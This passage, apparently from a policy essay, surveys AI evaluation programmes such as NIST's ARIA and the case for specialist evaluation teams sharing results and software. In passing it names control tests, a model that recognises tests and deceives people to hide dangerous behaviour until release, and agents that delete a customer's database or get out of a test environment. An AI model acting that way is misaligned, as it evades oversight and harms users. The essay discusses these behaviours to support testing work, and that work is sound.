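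In 2024, NIST started a programme called ARIA, which combines tests of models, attempts to make them misbehave, and trials in realistic use. NIST (2024) says the aim is to learn whether systems will be reliable, safe, secure, private and fair once people use them. In March 2026, NIST's CAISI published a report on monitoring AI systems after release.

A newer NIST programme addresses leaked test answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that outside experts can contribute data that developers never see. NIST then tests leading models on the data and gives the experts the results. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme is voluntary and will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Private data would be equally useful for a virology test, but NIST would need to protect dangerous questions from theft as well as hide them from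 developers.

NIST is also drafting a method for organisations to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method as an alternative to using the same test for everyone. It suits everyday testing particularly well, since a hospital and a bank need a model to do different things.

NFHA and 17 other civil society groups asked NIST to go further on discrimination by recommending tests for unequal treatment wherever AI affects important decisions, such as those about housing, loans or jobs. One such test gives a model identical requests from people of different races and compares the answers. The groups argue that a technically sound evaluation can still miss the most important harms if nobody includes them at the design stage.

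The international network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has moved towards shared methods. It now concentrates on the science of measurement and says that businesses and governments need good evaluators to decide how to adopt AI. Its 2026 guide would help someone test a model's knowledge of either virology or tax law. However, the guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards or propensity, or trials with people, which are among the areas where the programmes most need to work together.

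### Specialist teams and shared work

Security and differences in expertise are good reasons to keep some of the work separate. Dangerous-capability evaluators may need a model with its safeguards removed, and Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security when government institutes receive such a model. Giving every bias researcher the same access would increase the risk of a leak for little benefit. The tests also require different experts. A virologist who can judge whether advice about growing a virus would work may know nothing about housing discrimination.

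The two programmes also need different techniques. Besides capability and propensity, Grey and Segerie list a third category, control, or whether safety measures still work if a model tries to get around them. A laboratory that lets agents work on its own code may badly need a control test, while an office that buys a writing assistant is unlikely to need one.

But completely separate teams can make bad decisions about safeguards. In the invented example, a biosecurity team that saw only the results for dangerous questions would choose the stricter filter. An everyday testing team that saw only the results for harmless questions would choose the second check, or no filter. Someone has to combine the two sets of results before the developer decides.

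Separate teams may also overlook risks that come from a combination of abilities. Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that can both recognise a test and deceive people. Either ability may seem manageable alone, but a model with both could hide dangerous behaviour until after release.

Shared incident reports could serve both kinds of test. The Princeton University researchers point to aviation, where people can report problems anonymously and the whole industry learns from them. A similar system for AI could collect reports of an agent deleting a customer's database as well as reports of one getting out of a test environment. Investigators could then look for common causes, and the dangerous-capability and reliability teams could each write tests based on incidents they would otherwise never have seen.

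A reasonable arrangement would be to keep specialist teams but have them use the same software and the same format for recording results. Developers could then publish, for each model, its dangerous capabilities without safeguards, its refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests, and its error rates in ordinary use. Most of this would cost little extra for teams that already keep full logs. Tests of bias would still need separate funding or a legal requirement, because shared software gives developers no commercial reason to run them.
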